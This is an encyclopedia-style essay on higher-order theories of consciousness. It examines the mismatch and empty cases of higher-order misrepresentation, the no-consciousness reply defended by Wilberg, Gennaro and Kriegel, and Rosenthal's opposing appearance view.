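# The No-Consciousness Reply to Higher-Order Misrepresentation and the Evidence From Neuroscience

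## Higher-order theories and the problem of misrepresentation

Higher-order theories of consciousness, in philosophy and neuroscience, are about what makes a mental state conscious. According to these theories, a perception, pain or desire is conscious when the person who has it also represents herself as having it. This representation can be wrong. She might represent herself as seeing red when she is seeing green, or when she is in no visual state at all. Philosophers have argued since the late 1990s about what, if anything, she would then experience. The no-consciousness reply is that she has no conscious experience of the state she wrongly represents herself as being in. David Rosenthal, the main proponent of the higher-order approach, holds that she experiences whatever she represents herself as experiencing. Defenders and critics have both turned to neuroscience for support.

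### What makes a mental state conscious

Higher-order theories are about the difference between a person's conscious and unconscious mental states, not about whether the person is awake. In an example David Armstrong used in 1968, a driver deep in conversation covers several miles without any awareness of the road, though she must have been seeing it or she would have crashed. In blindsight, a more dramatic case, people with damage to the primary visual cortex may report that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess remarkably well whether an X or an O is there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, they can also reach for objects in the blind region at 80 per cent or more of normal accuracy.

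On a higher-order theory, the driver and the blindsight patient lack awareness of their own seeing. The driver's visual state of the road is a *first-order state*, a mental state about the world or the body. She has no *higher-order state*, a mental state about another of one's own mental states, to make her aware that she is seeing the road. This diagnosis rests on the *transitivity principle*, according to which a mental state is conscious only if one is suitably aware of oneself as being in it.

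Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, treat the principle as common sense that determines what a theory of consciousness has to explain. If someone were in pain but wholly unaware of it, we would not call the pain conscious. The word "suitably" excludes awareness that seems to depend on testimony or inference. A man who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous may become aware of his jealousy without it becoming conscious, because his awareness would also have to seem direct to him. The principle can look circular because it explains consciousness in terms of awareness. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that to be aware of something is to represent it, and that minds represent a great deal nonconsciously, as when a stimulus too brief to notice affects what a person does next.

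They also state the principle in a stronger form, with "when" in place of "only if". The "only if" version makes awareness necessary for a conscious state, so one can accept it and still insist that the first-order state must exist as well. But if awareness is sufficient, as "when" implies, it is hard to see why the first-order state has to exist.

Higher-order theorists disagree about what this awareness is. Armstrong and William Lycan likened it to perception, an inner scanning of one's own states. Rosenthal takes it to be a thought with a content such as "I am seeing red", and the debate about misrepresentation has mostly concerned *higher-order thoughts* of this kind, though inner perception could err in the same way. The thought is usually not itself conscious. If it had to be, it would need a further thought about it, and so on without end. It becomes conscious only when a third-order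 thought is about it, and on Rosenthal's theory this happens in introspection, when a person turns her attention from the apple to her seeing of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives another argument for this, based on Rosenthal's work. A nonconscious state has no higher-order thought about it and an introspected state has a conscious one, so an ordinary conscious state, which falls between them, should have a nonconscious one.

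The higher-order thought is nonconscious, so nobody can find it by introspection. Theorists posit it because of what it explains. The subject also can't check whether the thought agrees with its *target*, the first-order state it is about, because her only direct access to the target is through the thought.

### Seeing red, seeing green, seeing nothing

Higher-order theories are appealing in large part because they treat consciousness as a kind of representation. Many philosophers expect to explain representation in terms of causes and functions, and if these theories are right, the same explanation would cover consciousness. But representations can be wrong. Weisberg (2010) recounts in *Misrepresenting consciousness* that Armstrong already saw this problem: a causal process of self-monitoring can always misfire, since causes and effects are logically independent. For example, a woman could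 have the higher-order thought that she is seeing red whether or not her visual system is representing red.

| Case | Her first-order visual state | Her higher-order thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate case | seeing red | "I am seeing red" |
| Mismatch case | seeing green | "I am seeing red" |
| Empty case | none | "I am seeing red" |

Here, "seeing green" means only that she is in the visual state that green things normally produce. The dispute is about whether there is anything it is like for her to be in that state.

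In the accurate case, the woman in the table has a conscious experience of red, which is what higher-order theorists built their theories to explain. For the mismatch case, Joseph Levine distinguished three possible answers, using the example of a diskette case and the colours red and green. Gennaro (2015) revisits them in *Misrepresentation, Empty HOTs, and Intrinsic HOTs*. In the woman's case, the possible answers are that she experiences red, matching her thought; that she experiences green, matching her visual state; or that she has no conscious experience of colour. Critics have raised objections to each answer.

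If she experiences red, her visual state seems to contribute nothing, since she would have had the same experience without it. This is awkward for a theory meant to explain how the visual state becomes conscious. Rosenthal's view that higher-order thoughts have no sensory qualities of their own adds to the difficulty, because it is then unclear where the redness of her experience comes from.

Suppose instead that she experiences green. Then the higher-order thought seems to have no role, and Coleman (2015), in *Quotational higher-order thought theory*, wonders what its point is. A defender could say that the thought makes the experience occur while the visual state determines its colour. Weisberg finds this division of roles obscure. The thought would determine that there is something it is like for her without determining what it is like.

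If the woman experiences neither colour, both states keep a role, because an experience now requires them to agree. But this answer lacks a reason for the requirement. She has a visual state and a higher-order thought about it, which is the combination that was supposed to make a state conscious, and a thought can be about something and still be wrong about it. Coleman concludes that Rosenthal, at least, apparently cannot give this answer. Those who do, including Gennaro and Jonah Wilberg, need to add a condition on consciousness and justify it on grounds other than the wish to avoid the alternatives.

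A mismatch should also produce strange behaviour. Scott Sturgeon (2000) pointed out, against the inner-perception version of the theory, that a person with a first-order state of red and a higher-order perception of orange should be inclined to judge both "it's red" and "it seems orange", and no one appears to do this. Likewise, the woman in the table would call the thing in front of her green and insist that it looked red. This prediction assumes that judgements about the world draw only on first-order states. If the higher-order state also influences those judgements, she could be expected to say "red" both times, and her behaviour would not reveal the error.

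### Byrne, Neander and Levine

Rosenthal accepts that the woman in the mismatch case experiences red, and he says the same of the empty case. He holds that what it is like for her is subjectively indistinguishable across all three cases. Most of the critical literature focuses on this claim.

Byrne made an early attack in *Some Like It HOT* (1997). In Weisberg's reconstruction, Byrne starts with the empty case. If the woman can have her experience of red with no visual state present, the visual state does not help explain the experience even in the accurate case. The theory then has only one level, and a single thought must explain why there is something it is like for her. But if one state can do that alone, a first-order state might do it just as well, and the theory loses its advantage over simpler rivals. The theorist also has to explain why this thought gives rise to experience when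 other thoughts do not. The only remaining candidate is the thought's origin, since it seems to arise without inference. But adding that feature to a first-order state would not explain consciousness, so it is hard to see why it should help here.

Karen Neander's "The Division of Phenomenal Labor" (1998) is about whether the first-order or the higher-order state determines what an experience is like. Philosophers commonly take sensory qualities, such as the redness of seeing red, to be what an experience is made of. Higher-order theories assign these qualities to the first-order state. If that state could differ or be missing without changing the experience, the theory explains something other than sensory quality as people ordinarily understand it. Levine's *Purple Haze* (2001) combines two complaints, that the theory's explanatory structure collapses and that we cannot separate a conscious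 quality from our awareness of it without losing sight of what first needed explaining.

Byrne's argument assumes only that each part of a theory should contribute to its explanation, which a convinced reductionist can accept. But Neander and Levine assume that sensory quality constitutes experience, and Weisberg replies that this begs the question against anyone who defines consciousness by the transitivity principle.

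Uriah Kriegel (2003) added a puzzle that applies only to the empty case. If the woman is in a conscious state, it is unclear which state that is, because the visual state does not exist and she is unaware of the thought. Ned Block later made a related charge of incoherence. Rosenthal (2018) acknowledges that many people regard the misrepresentation objection as decisive.

The force of the misrepresentation problem varies with the theory. It is a well-known difficulty for theories that purport to explain phenomenal consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to be in a state. Gottlieb (2020) calls these theories ambitious in *On ambitious higher-order theories of consciousness*. Some theorists escape the empty case by making the higher-order element part of the conscious state itself, so that it cannot occur without a target. They may still face the mismatch case. Vincent Picciuto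 (2011) observed that nothing in Kriegel's version of this idea prevents a first-order content of green from combining with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow".

### Mild and radical misrepresentation

The division between the mismatch case and the empty case goes back to Neander. Kirkeby-Hinrup (2022) explains in *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* that Neander calls misrepresentation *mild* when the higher-order state is inaccurate about an existing first-order state, and *radical* when it represents the subject as being in a state she is not in.

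A moderate position would treat the two cases differently, holding that an error about an existing state distorts the experience, while a thought with no target produces no experience. This has some appeal because people do make small mistakes about their own minds. Weisberg imagines being aware of himself as angry about an incident at work when the real cause is his football team's poor play. Weisberg and Rosenthal note that taking green for turquoise is easier to accept than taking it for red. In such cases there is also an existing state to call conscious, so Kriegel's puzzle does not arise.

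Rosenthal argued in 2004 that there is no principled line between misrepresenting a state and representing one that does not occur. Suppose the target has property Q and the higher-order awareness is of a state with property P. We can say equally well that the awareness misrepresents the Q state or that it is of a P state that does not occur. So the woman's thought "I am seeing red" is either a mistake about her green state or a thought about a red state she is not in, and nothing in her mind seems to favour one description over the other. A larger discrepancy only increases, in Rosenthal's words, "the temptation to say the target is absent". Weisberg makes the same point about ordinary perception. If someone takes the laundry in the basement for pink elephants, we can say either that they misperceive the laundry or that they perceive elephants that are not there. And if any one property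 of a state can be misrepresented, it is hard to say why all of them could not be misrepresented at once.

This is a serious problem for the moderate position, because it makes the existence of an experience depend on which of two descriptions we choose for the same facts. Whether the woman experiences anything can hardly depend on that choice. A no-consciousness reply confined to the empty case has the same problem. Its defenders could extend the reply to every error, but then mistaking green for turquoise would eliminate the experience just as having no visual state would. Or they could accept that experience survives errors up to some size, but then they would have to explain why the limit falls where it does.

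The argument can also lead to opposite conclusions. Kirkeby-Hinrup takes it to show that mild misrepresentation is really radical misrepresentation, so every mismatch is an empty case. Weisberg and Rosenthal observe that a person who represents herself as being in a state is always in some state that could be the badly described target, which would make every empty case a mismatch.

Still, a blurred boundary can have clear cases on both sides, and a woman with no visual state at all looks like a clear case. A causal condition might supply the missing principle. On a formulation of the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a conscious state is the object of a higher-order thought and also causes that thought. If the woman's green state caused her thought, it is the target, however poorly the thought fits it. If no first-order state caused the thought, there is no target. The distinction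 then depends on what caused the thought, regardless of the size of the error. Rosenthal need not accept the causal condition, and those who do must still explain why a thought's origin should affect how things seem to the person who has it. But anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently probably has to defend a condition of this kind.

### Where the two states might be in the brain

To test any of this empirically, researchers need a way to find first-order and higher-order states in the brain. Most of the empirical debate rests on the working assumption that first-order states lie in sensory cortex, which for vision is at the back of the brain, and that higher-order states lie largely in the prefrontal cortex, at the front. The cases in the table then correspond to patterns of brain activity. In a mismatch case, prefrontal activity would represent the woman as seeing red while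 her visual cortex represented green. In an empty case, the same prefrontal activity would occur while her visual cortex represented no colour.

Researchers dispute the assumption, especially the part about prefrontal cortex. Gennaro, for example, thinks that many higher-order thoughts need only parietal, temporoparietal and cingulate areas. The part about sensory areas matters just as much for the empty case. If someone reports a vivid experience while a scan shows little activity in visual cortex, that is evidence of a missing target only if the first-order state could not have been somewhere else or too weak for the scanner to detect.

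## The no-consciousness reply in its main versions

Philosophers who give the no-consciousness reply agree that the woman in the empty case has no conscious experience of red, but they disagree about why, and about what happens in the mismatch case. Jonah Wilberg and Rocco Gennaro have defended the reply for higher-order thought theory. Uriah Kriegel reaches the same conclusion about the empty case from a different theory of what a conscious state is.

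A higher-order theorist gives up little by accepting the reply. Rosenthal claims that a suitable thought is enough for experience, even with no first-order state, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a higher-order theory can do without this claim. A theorist who drops it can still explain why the distracted driver sees the road nonconsciously. Kriegel's puzzle about which state is conscious in the empty case disappears, since no state is. Byrne's argument that the theory has only one level also loses its starting premise, because the visual state is again necessary for the experience. But the theorist still needs a reason to think the visual state is necessary.

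### Wilberg's argument from existing states

Wilberg published his "No Consciousness Account" of empty higher-order thoughts in 2010. Jacob Berger's *Consciousness is Not a Property of States* sets it out in detail before rejecting it. The account's main premise is that consciousness is a property of mental state tokens. A token is a particular occurrence, such as the woman's seeing red at noon today, while the type, seeing red, is something she and other people can do on many occasions. The premise fits how higher-order theorists often talk, since they say one and the same perception can be nonconscious at one moment and conscious the next.

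In the empty case, the woman's thought represents a token of seeing red, but no such token exists. Something that doesn't exist has no properties, so it can't be conscious. The thought is not conscious either, because she has no further thought about it. So her thought does not put her in a conscious state. For Wilberg, to say that she is in a conscious state of seeing red can only mean that such a token exists and is conscious.

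He could make a similar point about awareness. We would not ordinarily say that someone is aware of a red apple if there is no apple. If awareness requires its object to exist, then in the empty case the woman only represents a visual state and is not aware of one. So even the stronger form of the transitivity principle, on which awareness of a state is sufficient for the state to be conscious, would not imply that she has a conscious experience of red.

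Rosenthal suggested in 2000 that the conscious state in such cases is merely notional, meaning it exists only as what the thought is about. People do ascribe properties to things that don't exist, as when they call Santa Claus jolly. Wilberg replies that things that don't exist can't have real properties, and he takes consciousness to be a real property. Rosenthal could avoid this objection only by denying that consciousness is a property of existing states, which Wilberg thinks would fundamentally revise the theory.

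Berger accepts the denial and argues that it revises nothing. He thinks that it is individuals who are conscious, and that Rosenthal never said otherwise. Berger and Brown later used the same idea in *Conceptualizing Consciousness* against three more recent objections to the theory. Berger also finds it mysterious how a thought could make its target conscious, since thinking that an apple is red does not give the apple a new property.

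This last objection is weaker than it looks. A thing can acquire a relational property without changing internally, as a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child. Wilberg could say that a visual state becomes conscious in this way, by becoming the object of a suitable thought. Berger allows that an accurate thought gives its target such a property, but says consciousness doesn't require it because a suitable thought is sufficient by itself. Wilberg denies that a suitable thought is sufficient, so the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

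Wilberg's own concession creates a more serious problem. According to Berger, he grants that in the empty case it subjectively seems to the woman that she sees red, and denies only that she consciously sees it. He then has to explain how consciously seeing red differs from its seeming to her, directly and unreflectively, that she sees red. Many people would say it doesn't. If Wilberg means some thinner kind of seeming, like a belief with no feel of its own, he needs to say more about it.

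### Tip-of-the-tongue states

The argument about tokens doesn't cover the mismatch case, where a token does exist. For that case, Wilberg relies on Rosenthal's discussion of tip-of-the-tongue states. A reader may be certain that she knows who wrote a novel and still be unable to produce the name. She is aware that she knows it, yet her knowledge that the author is Joyce is not conscious. Wilberg concludes that a thought can make a state conscious only if it represents, "at least roughly accurately, the individuating features of that state". The reader's thought leaves out the individuating feature, that the author is Joyce.

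Wilberg holds that a state is conscious only in the respects that the higher-order thought represents accurately. Suppose a man sees a red apple but has the higher-order thought that he is seeing a green one. His thought is right about the apple but wrong about the colour, so on Wilberg's view he consciously sees an apple but does not consciously experience red or green. Wilberg describes this requirement for consciousness as a "(rough) correspondence between appearance and reality".

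Berger answers that the reader's thought, "I know the author's name", is accurate, because the reader does know it. She only lacks the more specific thought "I know that the author is Joyce". The example shows that a person's conscious state corresponds to the description in her higher-order thought. It doesn't show that the description has to be true, because the reader makes no mistake about her own mind. This seems right, since tip-of-the-tongue states involve leaving something out, while the misrepresentation problem is about adding something that isn't there.

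Wilberg might instead derive his accuracy condition from the premise about tokens. If a state is conscious in respect of some feature, and consciousness belongs to the state itself, then presumably the state must have that feature. A green state can't be conscious in respect of its redness, because it has none. He would then need the tip-of-the-tongue cases only to show that the thought must also represent the feature. But his whole account would depend on the premise that Berger rejects.

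It is also unclear how to divide a visual state into respects. The man with the apple is wrong about which colour he is seeing, but right that he is seeing some colour. If that is enough for him to see colour consciously, he sees the apple as coloured but not as any particular colour, which is hard to imagine. If it is not enough, he consciously sees the apple's shape with no colour at all, not even grey, which is no easier to imagine.

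Wilberg's account makes Rosenthal's argument about mild and radical misrepresentation less threatening. We can describe the man's thought as an error about his actual visual state, which represents a red apple and no green, or as a thought about a nonexistent state of seeing a green apple. Either way, he has no conscious experience of green. But he consciously sees an apple only on the first description. Wilberg therefore needs to explain what makes a thought about one state rather than another. The causal condition discussed earlier, that a thought is about the state that caused it, might do this.

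### Gennaro's complex state

Gennaro calls his theory the *wide intrinsicality view*. Rosenthal treats the visual state and the thought about it as separate, and holds that the visual state is the conscious one. Gennaro instead counts both as parts of the conscious state, drawing its boundary widely enough to make the thought intrinsic to it. The thought remains nonconscious, and the person's attention stays on the apple. Gennaro proposed versions of this view in 1996, 2004 and 2006, and defended it at length in his book *The Consciousness Paradox* (2012).

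Gennaro bases part of his case for the view on neuroscience. He finds it odd that what makes a mental state conscious would lie entirely outside that state. If researchers discover the brain processes that make a mental state conscious, he expects them to count those processes as part of the conscious brain state. He suggests that feedback loops in the brain could connect these processes to the rest of the state.

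Gennaro also has a theory of what the higher-order thought contributes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the senses supply information, some of which becomes nonconscious mental states. These become conscious when a higher-order thought applies concepts to them. A person consciously sees a blue house as a blue house partly because she applies the concepts "blue" and "house" to what her senses supply. In the empty case, the woman's thought has no first-order state to apply its concepts to, which gives Gennaro a reason for his verdict that does not depend on how we use the phrase "conscious state".

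He argues more directly that a thought could not produce an experience on its own. In the empty case, the thought is nonconscious and there is no other relevant state that could be conscious, so it is hard to see how the woman could be having an experience.

However, the argument can't rest only on the fact that the thought is nonconscious, because in Gennaro's own complex state neither part is conscious by itself, yet the two together produce an experience. He has to say that the visual state contributes something the thought cannot. The obvious candidate is sensory information, as his account of how concepts are applied suggests. But a defender of Rosenthal can reply that the thought represents the woman as having that information, and that this is enough for it to seem to her that she sees red.

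Defenders of Rosenthal often support this reply by comparing the empty case to a hallucination. Someone can have an experience of a dagger when there is no dagger, so perhaps someone can have an experience as of seeing red when she isn't seeing anything. Gennaro rejects the comparison because it confuses two levels. A hallucination is a conscious state directed at the outside world, so its inner counterpart would be a conscious state directed at one's own mind, which is introspection. Gennaro accepts that introspection can go wrong. A man who attends to his feelings might decide that he is angry when he is afraid. But the woman in the empty case is not introspecting, because her thought about her own mind is not conscious.

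He seems right that the two cases have different structures, but it is less clear that Rosenthal needs them to be the same. The comparison helps to show that things can seem different from how they are, and one might accept this about the mind without thinking that an empty thought is an inner hallucination.

Richard Brown used Gennaro's view of introspection against him in a review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Suppose a woman sees red, has an accurate higher-order thought about it, and then introspects, but her third-order thought wrongly represents her as seeing green. Gennaro holds that in introspection the third-order thought determines how things appear, so it should seem to her that she is consciously seeing green. Brown asks why a mistaken second-order thought should not have the same effect. Gennaro can answer that in ordinary experience the thought and its target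 are parts of a single state, while introspection leaves more room for error. But this answer assumes the wide intrinsicality view, and it doesn't explain why being part of the same state would prevent a mistaken thought from affecting how things seem.

### What Gennaro says about misrepresentation

In a critical review of the book, David Pereplyotchik accused Gennaro of an "intrinsic-ergo-accurate fallacy", that is, of inferring that because the higher-order thought is part of the conscious state, it must represent the rest of that state accurately. That would be a bad inference, because something can misrepresent itself, as the sentence "This sentence has ten words" does.

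Gennaro replies that he never made the inference. He had written only that misrepresentation *seems* harder to make sense of if the thought is intrinsic, and he had tried not to rely on this. He also doubts that sentences and pictures tell us much about conscious states, because they are neither psychological nor neurophysiological. He does claim in the book that misrepresentation cannot occur between the two parts and still result in a conscious state. In his reply to Pereplyotchik he restates this more carefully, saying that misrepresentation can occur but cannot "result in a conscious experience reflecting incompatible concepts". "Red" and "green" are incompatible when applied to the whole of the same surface, while "crimson" and "red" are compatible.

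On its own, the restated claim is too weak to rule out the *appearance view*, Rosenthal's position that the higher-order thought alone fixes what the subject experiences. On that view, a woman in a green state who thinks she is seeing red has an experience of red and nothing else. Her experience would reflect one colour concept, so it would not reflect incompatible ones. To exclude this, Gennaro needs the conditions under which a thought can shape an experience at all. In his book he says that the content of the thought determines how the person experiences things provided that one of the following is true:

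- The concepts in the thought match those in the first-order state, fully or partly.
- The thought contains more specific concepts than the first-order state.
- The first-order state contains more specific concepts than the thought.
- The concepts in the thought can combine to match the concept in the first-order state.

He added these conditions to deal with unusual cases, such as drawings that can look like either a vase or two faces, and associative agnosia, in which people see an object but cannot recognise it by sight. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a patient looking at a whistle. On Gennaro's account, the patient's first-order state may still represent a whistle, while the higher-order thought applies only concepts such as "silver", "roundish" and "object". This is a partial match, so the patient consciously experiences a silver, roundish object that has lost its meaning.

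The example shows that Gennaro does not think every imperfection in the higher-order thought eliminates experience. But it has the same limitation as Wilberg's tip-of-the-tongue example, because the patient's thought leaves out the whistle without representing anything false. The Internet Encyclopedia also mentions another possible description, that these patients consciously perceive objects without applying the relevant concepts at all. Agnosia is therefore consistent with Gennaro's conditions but gives little support to the part that critics dispute.

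Brown objects that requiring a match is ad hoc. A mismatch still combines a visual state with a thought about it, and Gennaro himself says that the content of the thought determines what the experience is like. On Gennaro's account, the feature that would have been conscious is missing. If the woman thinks she is seeing green while her visual state represents red, there is no green in the visual state to become conscious. Brown answers that this makes the first-order state the source of the greenness in ordinary experience, and that it is then puzzling why that state can't produce greenness without the thought.

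Gennaro has a reasonable reply to this last point, since two things can each be necessary without either being sufficient. The visual state might supply the green and the thought might make it conscious. But his second condition does not fit this account. Suppose the visual state represents red but no exact shade, and the thought is "I am seeing crimson". The thought is more specific than the visual state, so the condition is met and the woman experiences crimson, even though her visual state did not supply that shade. If a thought can add crimson to an experience of red, Gennaro needs to explain why it could not also change the red to green, or supply the red where there was nothing.

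### Binding the parts together

Weisberg and Rosenthal raise a different problem for the wide intrinsicality view. If Gennaro has only changed what counts as part of the conscious state, he has restated the standard theory, and the thought could still occur without the target. If he means more than this, something must ensure that the target is present and that the thought matches it. They call this "glue" and say it is unclear what it could be.

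Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, had made a similar complaint that treating two states as parts of one whole places no limit on what they represent. A first-order state that represents a circle and a thought that represents it as a state of seeing a square could belong to the same whole. Gennaro wrote in 2006 that the mind nonconsciously "synthesizes" the data of experience, and he had earlier suggested that feedback loops in the brain carry out this synthesis. Picciuto finds the idea of synthesis vague. Feedback loops may explain how the brain connects the parts, but it doesn't follow that the parts have to agree.

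Kriegel also thinks that Gennaro's whole is merely notional, since a theorist could choose to regard any two states as one. He distinguishes a sum, such as a pile of bicycle parts, which exists as long as its parts do, from a complex, such as a bicycle, which exists only when its parts are connected in the right way. On Kriegel's theory, a conscious state is a complex that represents itself, in that one part represents another. If either part is missing, there is no complex and so no conscious state.

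Picciuto proposes that a real psychological process connects the parts, and suggests that it could be similar to binding. When a tennis player sees a ball coming towards her, different areas of her brain process its shape, colour and motion, yet she perceives a single moving ball. On one widely accepted account, published by Christoph von der Malsburg in 1981, the brain binds these features when the neurons representing them fire within milliseconds of one another. Picciuto describes how binding might produce a conscious state. A woman enters a nonconscious state of seeing red. Almost at once, while that state is still active, a higher-order representation of it also becomes active. This near-simultaneous activity binds the two into a new state, which is the conscious one.

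If there is no visual state, there is nothing to bind, so Kriegel can give the no-consciousness reply to the empty case without requiring accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he argues that a genuinely integrated state should have causal powers that the unconnected pair of states would lack. Researchers could in principle look for such powers, so his proposal is more than a choice about where to draw boundaries.

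But binding doesn't prevent the mismatches that Picciuto found in Kriegel's theory, because two states could become active at nearly the same time whether or not their contents agree. So the no-consciousness reply follows from Kriegel's theory only when the target is missing, and the theory leaves the other cases open.

Weisberg and Rosenthal question the reply even for the empty case, asking why the higher-order awareness could not become active without a target. We might not call the result a conscious state, but the woman would still be aware of herself as seeing red. Kriegel accepts the transitivity principle, and they think this awareness should then be enough for there to be something it is like for her. Kriegel could respond, as Wilberg might, that awareness of a state requires the state to exist. But he would still have to explain how things seem to the woman when she represents herself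 as seeing red and no such state exists.

Two other theories rule out empty higher-order states by definition. Robert Van Gulick holds that a first-order state becomes conscious when it is taken up into a larger, globally available state, and that its links to other systems implicitly give it higher-order content. Without a first-order state, there is nothing to take up. Peter Carruthers used to hold that a perception acquires higher-order content because it is available to the system we use for thinking about minds, so that content can't occur without the perception. Picciuto objects that both theories explain a present experience by what other systems *could* do with a state. He adds that Carruthers's theory may still allow mismatches, because a system might use a perception in a way that gives the perception the wrong higher-order content.

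### Four cases compared

The table applies the versions defended by Wilberg, Gennaro and Kriegel to four cases. Most of the discussion has been about the first and last cases. The entries for the middle two are what the conditions in these versions seem to imply.

| First-order state | Higher-order thought | Wilberg | Gennaro | Kriegel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seeing red | "I am seeing green" | conscious, but not as red or green | no experience of colour | conscious if bound; colour unclear |
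| seeing crimson | "I am seeing red" | conscious as red, but not as crimson | experience of red | conscious if bound; probably red |
| seeing green | "I am seeing turquoise" | depends on what counts as roughly accurate | depends on whether the concepts match | conscious if bound; colour unclear |
| none | "I am seeing red" | no conscious experience | no conscious experience | no conscious experience |

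The crimson case is the easiest for everyone. The thought leaves out the exact shade, but it is true, since crimson is a shade of red. Rosenthal would also say that the woman experiences red. A higher-order thought can differ from its target without misrepresenting it, and examples of this kind can't show which theory is right about errors.

When the woman is in a red state and thinks she is seeing green, Wilberg and Gennaro agree that she experiences neither colour. Wilberg says explicitly that she can still be conscious of other things, such as the shape of an apple, if her thought about them is right. Brown takes Gennaro to hold that there is no conscious state in a mismatch. The Internet Encyclopedia says more narrowly that there is no experience of colour, and the condition about partial matches suggests that other parts of the experience could survive. Kriegel would allow a conscious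 state, but his theory doesn't determine which colour she would experience.

The turquoise case is the most difficult. Turquoise lies between green and blue. If we count it as a kind of green, the woman's thought is more specific than a visual state that represents only green, and by Gennaro's second condition she experiences turquoise. If we count it as a separate colour, the two concepts are incompatible, and she should experience no colour. It seems implausible that an experience could disappear because of how people classify turquoise. If Gennaro said instead that "green" and "turquoise" partly match, then on his conditions the thought would determine the experience, and she would experience turquoise, as she would on the appearance view. For small errors of this kind, his position would be hard to distinguish from Rosenthal's.

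Wilberg has a similar problem with the word "roughly". If turquoise is close enough to green, the state is conscious in respect of its colour, but he doesn't tell us whether the experience would be like seeing green or turquoise. If it isn't close enough, a slight error removes colour from the experience. He could avoid a sharp limit by saying that a colour state becomes less conscious as the thought becomes less accurate, but he would then have to explain what it is for a colour state to be only partly conscious.

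### Conceptual, stipulated and causal readings

The reply can be a claim about what "conscious state" means, an extra condition in a theory, or a prediction about when higher-order thoughts occur. Each version needs a different kind of support, and philosophers do not always distinguish them.

On the *conceptual* reading, the idea of a conscious state implies that there is none in the empty case, because a state must exist to be conscious. Wilberg's argument about tokens is of this kind. Its weakness is that we can accept the conclusion and still wonder what things are like for the woman. Even if nobody can see a dagger that isn't there, a person who hallucinates one may still have an experience. Wilberg can add that to have an experience just is to be in a conscious state. But Rosenthal can then reply that since it seems to her that she sees red, she must be in a conscious state. Rosenthal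 has said that a person can be "in a conscious state" without being in the state she is aware of herself as being in. The meaning of "in a conscious state" will probably not settle which of them is right.

On the *stipulated* reading, the theorist adds a condition, for example that the thought must match its target or belong to the same complex. Kirkeby-Hinrup thinks the reply in its theoretical form is a stipulation of this kind, and gives Gennaro's intrinsic relation as an example. He finds it coherent but says it depends on an intuition that others in the debate do not share. Adding a condition to a theory is fine if it explains something the theory could not explain before. Gennaro tries to do this with his account of how concepts enter into experience, but so far the appearance view can also describe the cases he uses to illustrate his conditions. Kirkeby-Hinrup concludes that the reply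 needs empirical support, especially if its defenders hold that damage to the processes behind consciousness can destroy an experience but never distort it.

On the *causal* reading, a missing target stops the higher-order thought from forming. Weisberg and Rosenthal, citing Gennaro's book, describe how this might happen. The higher-order state might need feedback from the first-order state to become active. A severe mismatch between the two might also keep it from becoming active, while a smaller one, such as green represented as turquoise, might not. Gennaro's feedback loops might then make large disagreements rare or impossible in a normally functioning brain, though they would not guarantee that the two states agree.

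This differs from the Stanford Encyclopedia's condition that the first-order state must cause the thought. A thought that arose in some other way would fail that condition but could still occur. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who comes to think that he is cheerful because he nonconsciously noticed his smile and the spring in his step. Rosenthal allows that such a thought can make cheerfulness conscious. If thoughts can arise like this, a man smiling only out of politeness might come to think that he is cheerful when he isn't. A defender of the causal reading has to say either that this doesn't happen or that such thoughts aren't the kind that matters for consciousness. The encyclopedia suggests that a higher-order theorist could, and perhaps should, take the second option by excluding thoughts that depend on self-interpretation.

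Weisberg and Rosenthal think the causal reading misses the point of the misrepresentation objection. Even if empty thoughts never occur, we can ask what explains the experience when the thought is accurate, and they hold that the thought's content alone explains it. This is a fair reply to anyone who offers the causal reading as a theory of what determines experience, since Rosenthal could accept that a target is always present and still maintain that it contributes nothing to what the experience is like. But the causal reading, if true, would answer the narrower question of whether people ever have experiences with no first-order state.

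Unlike the other readings, the causal reading also predicts that the woman in the empty case should have no inclination to say she is seeing red, because the missing target prevents her from thinking that she is. For Wilberg and Gennaro, she may well have the thought, and she might sincerely report seeing red without having that experience. Wilberg allows for such reports because he thinks people can unwittingly make up stories about their own experience. A clear case of someone sincerely reporting seeing red without any first-order visual state would therefore count strongly against the causal reading. It would count against Wilberg and Gennaro only if we had reason to believe the report.

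## The opposing view that experience follows the higher-order state

Suppose the woman in the empty case sincerely reports that she sees red. On the appearance view, she is wrong about what her visual system is doing, but she has the experience she describes, because her higher-order thought is enough for it. Rosenthal has long defended this view. Ned Block argued in 2011 that it contradicts itself, and Rosenthal, Josh Weisberg, Jacob Berger and Richard Brown have offered different replies.

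### Appearance and reality in one's own mind

Rosenthal thinks that people can be wrong about their own minds in the same two ways that they can be wrong about an apple: they can see a green apple as red, or seem to see an apple when there isn't one. On his view, to be in a conscious state is for it to appear to you, directly, that you are in that state, and the higher-order thought makes it appear so. The thought determines what the experience is like even when it is false. Berger and Brown stress that this does not make consciousness an illusion, because the woman's thought exists and it really does seem to her that she is seeing red.

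Levine asks what it is like for someone who has a sensation of red but represents herself as having a sensation of green. On this view, she experiences green. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and Mental appearance*, holds that the sensation's only role here is to cause the higher-order awareness, though he thinks sensations have many other effects. Unconscious sensations produce priming, in which a stimulus a person never noticed changes how she responds to later ones. They probably also contribute to the Stroop effect, in which a colour word is harder to process when the ink is a different colour. Lau and Brown, in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations*, observe that if the experience followed the first-order content instead, we would in a sense have rejected the higher-order approach.

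Rosenthal's most general argument that consciousness can misrepresent does not rely on a higher-order theory. Conscious sensations of red, green and blue differ in quality but share the property of being conscious. So being conscious is a different property from being a sensation of red, and Rosenthal sees no reason why the first could not misrepresent the second. The argument applies whether the properties belong to two states or one, so even a state that represents itself, as on Kriegel's theory, could be wrong about itself.

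One might reply that being conscious is just a general version of the specific qualities, as being coloured is a general version of being red. Rosenthal answers that thoughts and desires can be conscious even though they arguably have no sensory qualities. He adds that a general property is still distinct from its specific versions, as being an animal is distinct from being a horse.

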